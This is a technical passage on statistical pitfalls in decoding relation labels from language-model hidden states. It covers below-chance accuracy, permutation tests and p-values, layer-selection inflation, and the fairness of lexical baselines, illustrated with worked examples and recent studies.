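The error can go either way, depending on what the researcher counts as n. *The Statistical Analysis of Multi-Voxel Patterns in Functional Imaging* simulated brain scans with no signal, using 15 blocks of scans for each of two conditions. A binomial test with n = 15 gave a significant result in none of 1,000 data sets, although about 50 would be expected at the 5 per cent level. The paper then tested each block ten times, pairing it with different blocks from the other condition. Average accuracy stayed at 50 per cent, but counting the repetitions as separate tests greatly exaggerated significance.

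### Accuracies below chance

Cross-validation can also push average chance accuracy below 1/K. Vicidomini's 480 pairs, for example, include 60 for each of eight relations. A decoder that has learned nothing from the directions might always answer with the most common label in its training set. Leave-one-out cross-validation removes one fact at a time. When it removes a mother-tongue fact, 59 remain for training, against 60 for each of the other seven relations, so the decoder picks one of those seven and is wrong. The same happens in all 480 rounds, so its accuracy is 0 per cent instead of 12.5 per cent.

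Larger random folds weaken this effect without removing it. With two facts from each of two relations, there are three ways to split the four facts into halves. Two of them put one fact from each relation in each half, and the decoder's accuracy is 50 per cent on average. The third puts each relation in its own half, so the decoder always gives the wrong label. The average accuracy over the three splits is 33 per cent.

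This problem affects real decoders to different degrees. Logistic regression fits a constant for each relation that reflects how common the relation was in training, so when the directions are uninformative it can behave much like the majority rule. The nearest-centroid decoder has no such constant, and its centroids change little when they are averaged over 59 facts instead of 60. Stratified folds, which keep the relations in equal proportion, solve the problem for both decoders. *Short-Term Synaptic Plasticity Stabilizes Goal-Conditioned Dynamics in a Prefrontal Cortex-Inspired Reservoir Model* (2026), which decodes eight goals from a simulated brain circuit, uses five stratified folds and takes 12.5 per cent as chance.

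Even then, accuracy on a single data set can be well below chance. Jamalabadi and colleagues (2016), in *Classification Based Hypothesis Testing in Neuroscience*, simulated data sets with different sample sizes and amounts of signal. Accuracies below chance were common when the sample was small and the classes had similar averages. This happens because the training and test facts come from one fixed set, so if a relation's test facts lie above its overall average, its training facts must lie below it.

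With few facts, accuracy can fall far below chance even when the folds are balanced. Suppose each fact has a single coordinate, with two mother-tongue facts at −1 and 1 and two manufacturer facts also at −1 and 1, so that both relations average 0. If the training half contains the mother-tongue fact at −1 and the manufacturer fact at 1, those points are the centroids, and both test facts are misclassified because each lies at the other relation's centroid. Swapping the halves gives two more errors, so the accuracy is 0 per cent. In other data sets without signal, the relations' averages differ by luck and accuracy is above chance. Averaged over all possible data sets without signal, accuracy equals 1/K, provided the folds are balanced and the facts are independent. But a researcher has only one data set, and an accuracy far below 1/K may only mean that the relations' averages nearly coincide.

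Jamalabadi and colleagues recommend reporting p-values and null distributions from permutation tests. Etzel agrees in a blog post on their paper, but finds some of their null distributions very oddly shaped. A simple check on the folds is to replace the data with noise, as *AVID* (2026) did in a study of mental imagery. With the same labels, folds and number of coordinates, random features scored close to the nominal chance levels of 1/3 for colour and 1/5 for position.

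Noise of this kind cannot reveal a bias that comes from structure in the facts. BCCN Munich's *Multivariate classification of neuroimaging data* summarises later work by Jamalabadi and colleagues, who showed that groups of similar items within a class raise accuracy even when the classes do not otherwise differ. Facts that share an object are such a group. If "French" is the object of several mother-tongue facts, some in the training set and some in the test set, a decoder can label the test facts by recognising "French".

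## Permutation tests that shuffle relation labels

A permutation test avoids the binomial formula, which cross-validation makes unreliable. Many times over, the researcher shuffles the relation labels at random and reruns the analysis with the same directions and type of decoder. The resulting accuracies form the permutation null, which shows how high accuracy gets when the labels are unrelated to the directions. If the directions carry the relation label, the accuracy with the true labels should exceed nearly all of these accuracies.

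Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, trace permutation tests to Fisher, who in 1935 assumed that the researcher would go through every possible reordering, and to Dwass, who in 1957 examined using a random subset. In 2003, Golland and Fischl applied permutation tests to classifiers of medical scans, which have many coordinates and few examples, much like the directions of a language model.

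### Exchangeable labels

The null hypothesis is that the relation labels are independent of the directions. If it is true, the 480 directions in Vicidomini's data give no information about which sixty are labeled "mother tongue", and every way of assigning the same labels to the directions was as likely as the actual one. Labels with this property are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution.

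Experimenters can guarantee exchangeability by presenting stimuli in random order. Nobody assigns relations to facts at random, so the exchangeability of relation labels depends on the facts being independent draws. Facts that share an object are not independent, so the test may need to shuffle labels within groups.

Let a₀ be the accuracy with the true labels, and let a₁, …, a_B be the accuracies from B random shuffles. If the null hypothesis is true, the true labels are just one more random ordering, so a₀ is equally likely to take any rank among the B + 1 accuracies. Let b be the number of shuffles that do at least as well as a₀, and define

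p = (1 + b) / (B + 1).

The p-value is k/(B + 1) or less only when at most k − 1 shuffles reach a₀, which puts a₀ among the k highest accuracies. If the null hypothesis is true, this happens with probability k/(B + 1), or less if some accuracies tie. A researcher who rejects the null hypothesis whenever p ≤ 0.05 will therefore reject a true one at most 5 per cent of the time, for any decoder and any number of facts.

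Going from "exchangeable" to "just one more random ordering" requires a further condition. Phipson and Smyth justify the step by analogy with simulation, where a computer generates each data set independently. Hemerik and Goeman (2014), in *Exact testing with random permutations*, object that shuffled data sets all reuse the observed one, so they are independent draws only once we fix the collection of data sets that shuffling could produce. The observed data set counts as a random draw from that collection if the permitted shuffles form a group, meaning that leaving the labels alone is a permitted shuffle, each permitted shuffle can be undone by a permitted shuffle, and any two in succession have the same effect as a single permitted shuffle.

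The set of all reorderings is a group, but some plausible subsets are not. For example, a "balanced" shuffle of two equally large relations gives each new group half its facts from each old one. This cancels chance differences between the relations, which remain under the true labels, so the shuffled accuracies vary too little and false positives become too common. Discarding shuffles because they look too much like the original labels is a similar mistake.

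### The algorithm

1. Run the whole analysis with the true labels, including every choice that depends on them, and record the accuracy a₀.
2. Put the relation labels in a random order and attach them to the same directions. Each relation keeps its number of facts. A minimal pair has one direction and therefore one label.
3. Repeat the analysis with the new labels: form the folds, choose the settings, train the decoder, test it and record the accuracy.
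4. Do steps 2 and 3 B times, and count the b accuracies that equal or exceed a₀.
5. Report p = (1 + b)/(B + 1), together with the mean and 95th percentile of the shuffled accuracies.

Steps that don't use the labels don't have to be repeated for each shuffle. The language model processes each sentence only once, and the nearest-centroid decoder only has to recompute its averages for each shuffle, so 10,000 shuffles take little compute. Youssef and colleagues could have run the test without making any new edits. They would have had to refit the logistic regression for each shuffle, and also the principal component analysis, because they fit it on matrices chosen in equal numbers from each relation.

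A step that uses the labels has to be rerun for every shuffle. *Deep Learning in current Neuroimaging* (2021) compared two versions of the test. One extracted features from the brain scans again for every shuffle, and the other extracted them once from the original data, so that shuffling affected only the final classifier. If the extraction depends on the labels, the second version is too lenient, because it reuses features fitted to the true labels when it tests the shuffled ones.

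If the researcher shuffles the labels but keeps the original stratified folds, the folds no longer hold the relations in equal proportion. The shuffled accuracies can then average less than 1/K, which makes an ordinary accuracy look impressive by comparison. The researcher can avoid this by either forming new stratified folds for every shuffle or shuffling the labels only within each fold.

### Why p is never zero

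It is tempting to leave out both ones and report b/B, the share of shuffles that did at least as well as the true labels. Phipson and Smyth point out that b/B is an unbiased estimate of the p-value from all possible shuffles, and yet makes a bad p-value. If the null hypothesis is true and no accuracies tie, b is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to B. The probability of a false positive at level α is then

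P(b/B ≤ α) = (⌊αB⌋ + 1) / (B + 1),

where ⌊αB⌋ is αB rounded down. With 100 shuffles this is 5.9 per cent at the 5 per cent level, which hardly matters, but 2.0 per cent at the 1 per cent level, which is twice what it should be.

A p-value of zero also makes no sense, because the true labelling is one of the possible labellings and always ties with itself. Even a complete enumeration would therefore give a positive p-value, and a subset of the shuffles can't provide stronger evidence than all of them.

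P-values of zero do the most harm in studies with many tests, because they survive any correction for the number of tests. Phipson and Smyth give the example of testing 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each. About 30 genes would get a p-value of zero even if none had any effect. Similarly, if a researcher tested 29 levels of a language model with 100 shuffles per level, at least one level would have b = 0 in 25 per cent of studies without any signal, assuming the levels were independent. The correct formula gives that level p = 0.0099. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 per cent threshold by the number of tests, would require a p-value of at most 0.0017, which takes at least 579 shuffles.

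Vicidomini uses the correct formula. The p-value of 0.0099 for both relation decoders is 1/101, so none of the 100 shuffles did as well as the true labels. The paper also reports p = 0.005 for its truth axis, from 200 shuffles, and p = 0.0001 for the similarity between two models' arrangements of 33 relations, from 9,999 shuffles. Each of these is the lowest value its number of shuffles allows, so the p-values differ only because the numbers of shuffles differ, and they can't be used to compare the strength of the evidence. If Qwen's decoder labelled 178 of 240 independent facts correctly, it was 29 standard deviations above chance, and more shuffles would have kept lowering its p-value.

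Using more shuffles matters when the p-value is close to the significance threshold. Suppose that 4 per cent of all possible shuffles do at least as well as the true labels. A test with 100 random shuffles then gives p ≤ 0.05 only 63 per cent of the time, so two researchers with the same data and different random seeds could easily disagree. With 1,000 shuffles, that rises to about 93 per cent. Both tests are valid, but the one with fewer shuffles is more likely to miss a real effect.

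### Shuffling everything or only the test labels

A procedure that needs less compute trains the decoder once, keeps its predictions for the test facts, and shuffles only the test labels. Suppose the test set has two mother-tongue facts followed by two manufacturer facts, and the decoder predicts mother tongue, mother tongue, manufacturer, mother tongue, which is right for three of the four facts. The test labels can be arranged in six ways. Three of these arrangements agree with three of the predictions, and the other three agree with only one, so p is 3/6, or 0.5.

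*Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing* (Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman, 2016) compares shuffling only the test labels with shuffling all the labels and retraining, for a decoder trained on half the data and tested on the rest. The first method tests whether one particular decoder differs from chance, while the second tests whether the training procedure can produce any decoder that does. The first method's null hypothesis is that this decoder's predictions are independent of the test labels, and the second's is that the directions are. The first null hypothesis can be true when the second is false, for instance because the decoder had too few training facts to learn from.

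They prefer the full rerun, but have no formal analysis to support this and expect the difference to be negligible in large samples. This seems right for a single split into training and test facts. Either procedure is then valid, and the one that needs less computation may be the only practical choice.

In *MegNIST, A Benchmark for Non-Invasive Inner Speech Decoding*, Kwon, Somaiya and colleagues (2026) recorded the magnetic fields around one volunteer's head while he imagined saying the digits from zero to nine. They trained a neural network with about 78 million weights to identify the digit, using 10,000 trials for training and 1,000 more to choose the network's size. On a final 1,000 trials, from a separate recording run, the network was right 22.6 per cent of the time, against a chance level of 10 per cent. They then shuffled the 1,000 test labels 100,000 times without changing the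 predictions. No shuffle reached 22.6 per cent, so p = 1/100,001. They had good reason to keep the predictions fixed, because retraining a network of this size 100,000 times would have been impractical.

The test applies to one trained network. Kwon and colleagues had trained ten from different random seeds and picked one with typical accuracy instead of the best. Test accuracy across the ten had a standard deviation of 0.8 points, which is tiny compared with the lead of 12.6 points over chance. With a lead of one or two points, the choice of network could have changed the result.

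Their 99th percentile for shuffled labels was 12.2 per cent, which is also what the normal approximation to the binomial gives. This is no coincidence. If the true labels and the predicted labels are both spread equally over K relations, shuffling n test labels gives an average accuracy of 1/K and a standard deviation of

SD = √[(1/K)(1 − 1/K) / (n − 1)],

which is the binomial formula with n − 1 in place of n. Shuffling test labels therefore adds little to a binomial threshold when the predictions are balanced. It does help when they are not. A decoder that answers "mother tongue" for every fact gets the same accuracy in every shuffle, so its p-value is 1, as it should be.

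Because it resembles the binomial test, shuffling the labels while keeping the predictions fixed also has that test's problem with cross-validation. Each cross-validated prediction depends on the labels of the other facts, so different labels would have produced different predictions. Rerunning the full cross-validation for each shuffle accounts for this dependence.

Rerunning everything means pooling the training and test facts before shuffling the labels, which makes sense if both sets come from the same population. If researchers train on one template per relation and test on another, the sets aren't interchangeable, and they should shuffle the labels within each set separately.

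*Feature-Based Time-Series Analysis in R using the theft Package* (2022) describes software with a further shortcut. Besides a full rerun, the package offers a "model-free" option, which compares shuffled labels with the true labels and ignores the decoder's predictions. This amounts to random guessing when relations are balanced, but it can mislead when they are unbalanced. In the earlier example with 100 mother-tongue facts out of 240, shuffled labels match the true ones about 22 per cent of the time, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points, so a decoder that always answers "mother tongue" would appear highly significant. Balanced accuracy, which the package also offers, avoids this problem.

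A p-value above 0.05 from any of these procedures is weak evidence that the directions lack the relation label. Ramdas and colleagues calculated that, for a linear classifier and normally distributed data, an accuracy test needs more data than the best direct test, by a constant factor, to detect a difference between the averages of two groups. With a few dozen facts, an accuracy test can therefore miss a real difference.

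### Choosing the best layer

Researchers rarely know in advance which layer encodes the relation label, so they test every layer and report the highest accuracy. Suppose there are eight relations, 240 test facts and no signal in any layer. Accuracy at a single layer then reaches the binomial threshold of 16.7 per cent in fewer than 5 per cent of tests. With 29 independent layers, the highest accuracy would average 16.8 per cent and reach the threshold about 65 per cent of the time.

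The levels of a language model are far from independent, because each layer only adds to the residual stream, so the true inflation is smaller. No simple formula gives its size. But the shuffled runs can measure it, if every shuffle includes the same search:

A₀ = max over levels of the accuracy with the true labels,
A_j = max over levels of the accuracy in shuffle j,
p = (1 + number of shuffles with A_j ≥ A₀) / (B + 1).

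Within one shuffle, all levels must get the same shuffled labels. Shuffling separately for each level would treat the levels as independent and exaggerate the inflation. Comparing each level's accuracy with the distribution of the A_j also shows which levels pass, and this comparison already corrects for multiple tests.

Vicidomini's test of the truth axis works this way. It measures success by AUC, the probability that a random true sentence scores above a random false one, with ties counting half. This is the same measure as the adapter study's AUROC, written as a fraction. If two true sentences score 3 and 1 and two false ones score 2 and 0, the true sentence scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75.

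For each of 200 shuffles, Vicidomini swapped "true" and "false" at random within each pair, repeated the scan over levels and kept the highest held-out AUC. On 45 pairs of common facts, these maxima averaged 0.588, above the usual chance level of 0.5, and their 95th percentile was 0.664. An AUC of 0.62 would therefore be unremarkable. The observed AUC was 0.938, far above what the search produced with shuffled labels.

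The null mean of 0.588 is plausible. With 45 true and 45 false sentences and scores unrelated to the labels, the AUC has a standard deviation of about 0.06, so the best of 29 independent levels would average roughly 0.62. The null mean should be lower than that because the levels share most of their content.

Swapping labels within pairs doesn't change this axis. Vicidomini computes it from the matrix Σ dᵢdᵢᵀ, where dᵢ is the difference between the two hidden states of pair i. Swapping the labels turns dᵢ into −dᵢ, and (−dᵢ)(−dᵢ)ᵀ = dᵢdᵢᵀ. A shuffle changes only the labels used for scoring and which end of the axis counts as true. For this method, rerunning the whole analysis on shuffled labels is therefore close to shuffling the test labels and repeating the search over levels. A relation decoder is different, because shuffling the relation labels changes every centroid.

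Taking the maximum across levels in every shuffle corrects the p-value but leaves the reported accuracy inflated. Subtracting the average inflation under the null doesn't fix this, because the inflation is usually smaller when one level is clearly better than the rest. Choosing the level using only the training facts avoids the inflation. Vicidomini's relation decoder also avoids it, because it reads the layer after the one where truth is easiest to detect, and that layer was found without using relation labels.

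### Nine facts from three relations

With few facts, the number of possible shuffles limits the p-value. Nine facts, three from each of three relations, can carry their labels in

9! / (3! × 3! × 3!) = 1,680

different ways. It seems to follow that a perfect decoder could reach p = 1/1,680. But many of these labellings are the same to a decoder. If every "mother tongue" becomes "manufacturer" and the reverse, a decoder trained on the new names makes the same predictions under the new names, and its accuracy does not change. Three relations can swap names in 3! = 6 ways, so the 1,680 labellings form 280 groupings of the facts. The true grouping is one of them. A complete enumeration therefore cannot give a p-value below 6/1,680 = 1/280, or 0.0036.

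Phipson and Smyth describe the two-group version of this, in which swapping two equally large groups leaves the absolute value of a t-statistic unchanged. For other small designs the limits are:

| Relations | Facts per relation | Labellings | Distinct groupings | Lowest p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 20 | 10 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 4 | 70 | 35 | 0.029 |
| 2 | 5 | 252 | 126 | 0.008 |
| 3 | 2 | 90 | 15 | 0.067 |
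| 3 | 3 | 1,680 | 280 | 0.004 |
| 4 | 2 | 2,520 | 105 | 0.010 |

Six facts can't produce a significant result at the 5 per cent level in either arrangement, even if the decoder makes no mistakes. Relations with different numbers of facts don't produce duplicate labellings, because swapping their names would change how many facts each one has. For example, nine facts split into two, three and four have 1,260 distinct labellings. Duplicates also don't arise when the predictions stay fixed and only the test labels are shuffled, because renaming the labels then makes correct predictions wrong.

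About one in 280 random shuffles will reproduce the true grouping, so with 1,000 shuffles b is usually at least 3 or so. There is a 3 per cent chance that none does, and p may then come out as 1/1,001, below the supposed minimum. The test is still valid because its error rate already includes this possibility. When there are few possible labellings, (1 + b)/(B + 1) is slightly too conservative. For two groups of five, which have 252 distinct labellings, Phipson and Smyth calculate an exact p-value of 0.0080 when none of 100 shuffles reaches the result, while the formula gives 0.0099.

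Ties make small tests even more conservative. A decoder tested on nine facts has only ten possible accuracies, so many groupings share the same one, and every grouping whose accuracy equals a₀ counts towards b. If three other groupings also allow nine correct answers, the lowest possible p-value is 4/280. Hemerik and Goeman describe a version that multiplies the number of ties, including the true labelling's tie with itself, by a random number between 0 and 1. Its error rate is exactly the nominal one, but this small gain has a larger drawback, because two researchers with the same data can get different p-values.

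None of this affects Vicidomini's result. The 480 labels allow more than 10⁴²⁰ distinct groupings, so only the number of shuffles limits the p-value.

### Shuffling coordinates within relations

In *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance*, Ojala and Garriga (2010) study label shuffling, which they describe as a test of whether the classifier has found a real class structure. They add a second test that keeps the labels in place and shuffles the features within each class. For relation decoding, the classes are the relations and the features are the coordinates of the directions. The researcher shuffles each coordinate's values across the facts in a relation, independently of the other coordinates. This preserves each coordinate's distribution within the relation but combines values from different facts.

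The null hypothesis is that the coordinates are independent of one another within each relation. A small p-value means that the decoder does better on real directions than on shuffled ones, and so benefits from the way coordinates combine. For example, two mother-tongue facts might lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and two manufacturer facts at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Neither coordinate alone helps identify the relation, because each takes both values in both relations, but their product is always 1 for mother tongue and −1 for manufacturer. With many such facts, shuffling the second coordinate within each relation would mix the two patterns and reduce accuracy from 100 per cent to about 50.

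If the relations differ only in the average of one coordinate, the scrambling barely changes accuracy and the p-value is large. The decoder may still be right every time. The large p-value means only that it doesn't need combinations of coordinates.

The nearest-centroid decoder could not solve the example, since both centroids lie at (0, 0). Scrambling can still change its accuracy, because the decoder sums squared distances over coordinates, and errors in correlated coordinates may add up or cancel. The test result also depends on the choice of axes, because rotating the whole space can make independent coordinates dependent, even though it leaves all distances and nearest-centroid predictions unchanged. Since there is usually no strong reason to prefer one set of axes for a model's activations, a researcher should say which axes the test used and perhaps try another set.

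### What rejecting the null hypothesis establishes

A small p-value from shuffled relation labels shows that the labels and the directions are associated, but the association may involve only some of the relations. Suppose a decoder recognises every continent fact and guesses among the other seven relations for the rest. On 240 facts, it gets all 30 continent facts right and about 30 of the remaining 210, for an accuracy of about 25 per cent, well above the 16.7 per cent threshold. Recall for each relation would reveal that the decoder recognises only continent facts, which can't be seen from the p-value.

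Nor does the association need to come from anything the model has learned about the facts. Shuffling breaks the link between label and template along with every other link, so any trace of the template in the directions is enough to reject the null hypothesis. (Control tasks with random labels address a separate worry, that the decoder learns the labels by memorising.)

A method can get a small p-value without being very accurate. Vicidomini's lexical baseline scored around 40 per cent for both models. If Qwen's baseline labelled 94 of 240 facts correctly, it was more than twelve standard deviations above chance. In a test with 100 shuffles it would almost certainly get p = 0.0099, the same p-value as the write direction, which scored 35 points higher.

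## Lexical baselines built from the words of the facts

Almost any decoder that works from sentences should beat shuffled labels, as Vicidomini's lexical baseline does. In "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is French", the template, the object (a language) and the subject (a person) all help identify the relation, and a direction computed from the sentence can retain some information about all three.

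In a sense, the direction can't contain anything else. A language model computes the same hidden state every time it processes the same sentence, so the hidden state h is a function of the text T. For the relation label Y, the data-processing inequality then gives

I(Y; h) ≤ I(Y; T),

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. Hidden states therefore never hold more information about the label than the full text. They can still beat a simple decoder of the text, because the model has rearranged the information using what it learned in training. A word count treats "Lancia" and "Ferrari" as unrelated strings, while a model that has learned that both make cars may give them similar vectors. A lexical baseline measures how far a simple decoder gets without the model's help.

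### From word counts to the model's own embeddings

The simplest baseline counts the words of the full prompt. TF-IDF, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency, also weights them by rarity:

weight of a word = (its count in the prompt) × log(N / number of prompts that contain it),

where N is the number of prompts. With 480 prompts, a word found in all of them has weight 0. A word found in 60 of them, as "tongue" might be, has weight log 8, or 2.1. A surname that occurs once has weight 6.2, the highest possible, although it is useless for labelling any other fact. The baseline ignores word order and knows nothing about the world. But each CounterFact template belongs to only one relation, so if the training facts include every template, this baseline should label nearly every fact correctly from words like "tongue", and a direction could hardly beat it. It is informative only if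 the test facts use wording that the training facts lack.

Giving the baseline only the subject and object removes the template. For a minimal pair, it should get both objects, since the direction was computed from both. The baseline is too weak when names don't recur. For example, the decoder can't use "Lancia" to predict the relation if the name is missing from the training facts. Adding short runs of letters helps a little, because many language names end in "-ish" or "-ese". When objects recur, the baseline can be very strong.

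Static word embeddings give each word one vector, learned from the words that appear near it in a large corpus. A decoder trained on "Ferrari" can label "Lancia" because the two names have similar vectors. These embeddings leave out context and work poorly for long or rare names. They also encode some facts about the world, so they are too strict a baseline for a researcher who wants to know whether a model has learned what Lancia makes.

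A sentence embedding comes from a separate neural network that processes the whole sentence in order. Calling it lexical is a stretch, since the network is itself a language model, and beating it shows only that one model's vectors suit the task better than another's. A more sophisticated baseline is also not always stronger. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) classified requests to AI assistants into eight types. A classifier using embeddings from the E5 model got 84.1 per cent right. One using TF-IDF on words and word pairs got 83.3 per cent, which rose to 86.0 when they added runs of letters.

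The last option is the model's own embedding layer, the vectors it assigns to tokens before any layer has processed them. These vectors cover the same tokens as the hidden states and have the same number of coordinates. Their average over a sentence roughly records which tokens it contains. Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026), in *From Encoding to Generation*, decoded ten emotions from short descriptions of situations, and this baseline scored 54.5 per cent, almost the same as TF-IDF with 54.6. The embedding at a single position, however, identifies only the token there. An early block, a layer or two further on, has mixed in some context, but it may already have computed part of what the researcher wants to credit to later layers. Using it as the baseline could therefore make the later layers' advantage look too small.

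For edited weights, the natural baseline is a decoder that takes the words for the subject and the new object as input. A researcher could also decode the relation from the key k, which the model computes at the subject before any edit. If k alone gave 80 per cent accuracy with ten relations in GPT-2 XL, little of the edited matrix's 85 per cent accuracy would be due to the edit.

### Conditions for a fair comparison

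The researcher should train and test both decoders on the same facts with the same splits, and tune them with equal care. Bollepally and colleagues come close to this. They used one split throughout. For the hidden states, they chose the layer and the strength of the penalty on large weights by cross-validation within the training set, and they tuned the penalty the same way for each baseline that needed one. They evaluated each selected probe on the test set once.

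Choo and colleagues tuned their hidden-state decoders and lexical baselines differently. For the decoders, they fixed the penalty and used 160 validation queries to choose the best layer for each of three labels. They tuned the penalty on those queries for the baseline built from runs of letters, but mention no tuning for the other two baselines. The difference probably matters little, because the decoders scored 6.5 to 8.8 points higher than the tuned baseline.

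Using the same type of decoder on both inputs can be unfair, because it may suit one better than the other. At their selected layer, Bollepally and colleagues got 63.6 per cent from the hidden states with logistic regression and only 52.1 with nearest centroids. If they had tried only nearest centroids, they would have concluded that TF-IDF beats the hidden states by 2.5 points, whereas with logistic regression the hidden states lead by 9. It is fairer to use the decoder that does best for each input in cross-validation on the training facts.

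The inputs should also have similar numbers of coordinates. TF-IDF vectors easily have thousands, Vicidomini's write directions have 2,048 or 3,072, and static embeddings often have 300. With a few hundred facts, a decoder with more coordinates overfits more easily. The researcher can reduce every input to, say, 50 principal components fitted on the training facts, and check that other numbers of components give similar results. This reduction can discard useful words, so the researcher should also try the full TF-IDF vector with a well-tuned penalty.

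When there are several baselines, the direction should have to beat the strongest one. If the researcher picks that baseline by its test accuracy, luck inflates its score and the direction's advantage comes out too small. Picking the best layer by test accuracy makes the advantage too large. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, does both on the same folds, choosing among four baselines and, in one of the models, 29 levels of the network. The best of 29 levels benefits more from luck than the best of four baselines, so Kazei expects a slightly positive margin even when the hidden states contain no signal. Shuffling the labels confirmed that margins of about one point are not evidence of a signal. Choosing both the layer and the baseline on the training facts avoids the problem.

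### Subtracting two objects of the same type

Vicidomini used the same pairs, nearest-centroid decoder and number of coordinates for the baseline as for the write direction, so the comparison is fair in these respects. The baseline's input is the difference between the hidden states of the true and false sentences at an early level, rather than what a middle layer adds. The paper doesn't specify the level for this result, but its other checks for surface wording use block 2.

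The trouble is the subtraction. Suppose that the early vector of an object has two coordinates, one for its type and one that distinguishes objects of that type:

| Pair | True object | False object | Difference | Difference of products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, English | (3, 1) | (3, −1) | (0, 2) | 3 − (−3) = 6 |
| Antarctica, Asia | (−3, 1) | (−3, −1) | (0, 2) | −3 − 3 = −6 |

The first coordinate of any of these words is enough to separate languages from continents. But the true and false objects have the same type, so subtracting one from the other cancels that coordinate, and the differences are identical for the two relations. A decoder that gets only the differences can't tell the relations apart.

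Averaging makes this worse. A relation's centroid is the average vector of its true objects minus the average vector of its false ones. An object that is true in ten pairs and false in ten others contributes nothing, so only objects that are more often true than false, or the reverse, affect the baseline.

The baseline of 39 or 42 per cent is thus a poor estimate of how well a decoder could do from the words alone. Three of the eight relations have languages as objects and two have countries, so a decoder that recognised only the object's type and guessed among the relations sharing it would average 62.5 per cent. Vicidomini's advantage would fall from 35 to 12 points for Qwen and from 40 to 19 for Llama if measured against that level.

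The write direction is also a difference, but it doesn't have the same handicap, because a feed-forward layer is nonlinear. The last column of the table gives the result if a layer multiplies the two coordinates before the subtraction. The products differ by 6 for the languages and by −6 for the continents, so the type is visible again. The feed-forward layers of Qwen and Llama do multiply pairs of computed quantities in this way. The calculation would be the same if the first coordinate stood for the template instead of the object's type. Vicidomini's comparison is therefore good evidence that the layer's response to the changed word depends on context, but weak evidence that the layer adds anything about the relation that a decoder couldn't get from the words.

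A better baseline would concatenate the vectors of the two objects and train a logistic regression on the result, so that nothing cancels.

### The object or the full stop

What an early layer can contain also depends on the token at which the researcher reads it:

| Level | Last token is the object | Last token is a full stop |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding layer | The difference between the two objects, or their last pieces | Exactly zero |
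| Early block | Mostly the objects, with some context | Whatever a few rounds of attention have brought from earlier tokens |

Vicidomini most likely measured the published accuracies at the object, since the older sentences had no full stop. The first version of the paper is less clear because it places the changed word "at or immediately before" the last token, which fits both columns.

The baseline's own score is consistent with this but doesn't prove it. If the token read is a full stop, all differences and centroids at the embedding layer are zero, so the decoder can only guess. A score near 40 per cent therefore rules out a full stop read at the embedding layer, but not one read at block 2.

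If Vicidomini repeated the comparison at the full stops, the baseline would probably drop and the advantage might grow, even though the words would be the same. This is because an early baseline at the full stop mainly measures how quickly attention moves information along the sentence.

The later version has this problem in its test of whether the arrangement of its 33 truth axes, one per relation, comes from the words. At the embedding layer, the differences are all zero, so the calculation returns the same arbitrary axis for every relation, whatever the sentences contain. All 528 cosines between axes therefore equal 1.0000, which doesn't support Vicidomini's conclusion that the model's blocks must build the arrangement. At the early block, the arrangements of different models hardly agree, with an average correlation of 0.027. But arrangements from the same model also hardly agree when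 Vicidomini draws a different sample of sentences, with average correlations between −0.04 and 0.12, depending on the model. A measurement this noisy would show no agreement between models even if the words did produce a shared arrangement. Comparing the embeddings of the objects themselves would properly test whether the arrangement comes from the words.

### Recent comparisons of words and hidden states

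Five studies from 2026, including the three already mentioned, compare hidden states with text classifiers on labels other than relations. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) decodes how well medical research supports a claim, on a four-grade scale. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (Jeong, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) decodes which of eight operations, such as recall or deduction, each passage performs in models' written reasoning on mathematical problems.

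| Study | Label | Model | Measure | Hidden states minus strongest text baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tayebi Arasteh | Grade of evidence | 22 models (median) | AUROC | −7.1 |
| Bollepally and colleagues | Emotion | Llama-3.2-3B | Accuracy | +9.0 |
| Jeong and colleagues | Reasoning operation | Qwen3-8B | AUROC | +8.8 |
| Choo and colleagues | Type of request | Four models | Accuracy | +6.5 to +8.8 |
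| Choo and colleagues | The same, with misleading wording | Four models | Accuracy | +19.5 to +23.6 |
| Kazei | Refusal or wrong answer | Qwen3-1.7B | Accuracy | +7.4 |
| Kazei | Refusal or wrong answer | Gemma 2 2B | Accuracy | +16.3 |
| Kazei | Refusal or wrong answer | Llama 3.2 3B | Accuracy | +2.2 |

All values are in points, but a point of AUROC is not equivalent to a point of accuracy.

Medical evidence is the one case where a lexical baseline beats the hidden states. Tayebi Arasteh trained on 14,425 claims and tested on 3,093. TF-IDF reached an AUROC of 78.9, while the hidden states of 22 models had a median of 71.8 and a maximum of 75.7. The likely reason is that a classifier can infer much of the grade by recognising each source's style. Nearly all claims with the lowest grade came from one database of clinical trials, and most with the highest grade came from a list of practices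 that later trials had overturned. Within a single source, the hidden states reached only 59.9. When Tayebi Arasteh trained on two grading systems and tested on a third, the hidden states scored 52.0, about the same as with shuffled labels. Because the hidden states scored well above chance on the main test, a comparison with chance alone would have suggested that the models represent the strength of evidence.

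For emotions, vocabulary is a less reliable guide. EmpatheticDialogues, the data set that Bollepally and colleagues used, labels "Someone broke my window with a soccer ball" as angry, though none of these words is about anger. They trained on 320 descriptions per emotion. Comparing two emotions at a time shows where the hidden states help:

| Pair of emotions | Hidden states | TF-IDF |
|---|---|---|
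| Furious, grateful | 98.0% | 87.5% |
| Devastated, sad | 75.5% | 66.7% |
| Angry, furious | 60.9% | 57.2% |
| Afraid, terrified | 60.3% | 61.4% |

The hidden states gain most over TF-IDF where the situations differ in meaning. "Afraid" and "terrified" describe much the same situations, so either method has little to tell them apart by. With less data, at 80 descriptions per emotion, the hidden states scored lower, at 58.7 per cent. Bollepally and colleagues don't report TF-IDF for this smaller set, but its score would probably fall too, since more of the test words would be new. With sixty pairs per relation, part of an advantage over word counts may come from test words that were missing from the baseline's training data.

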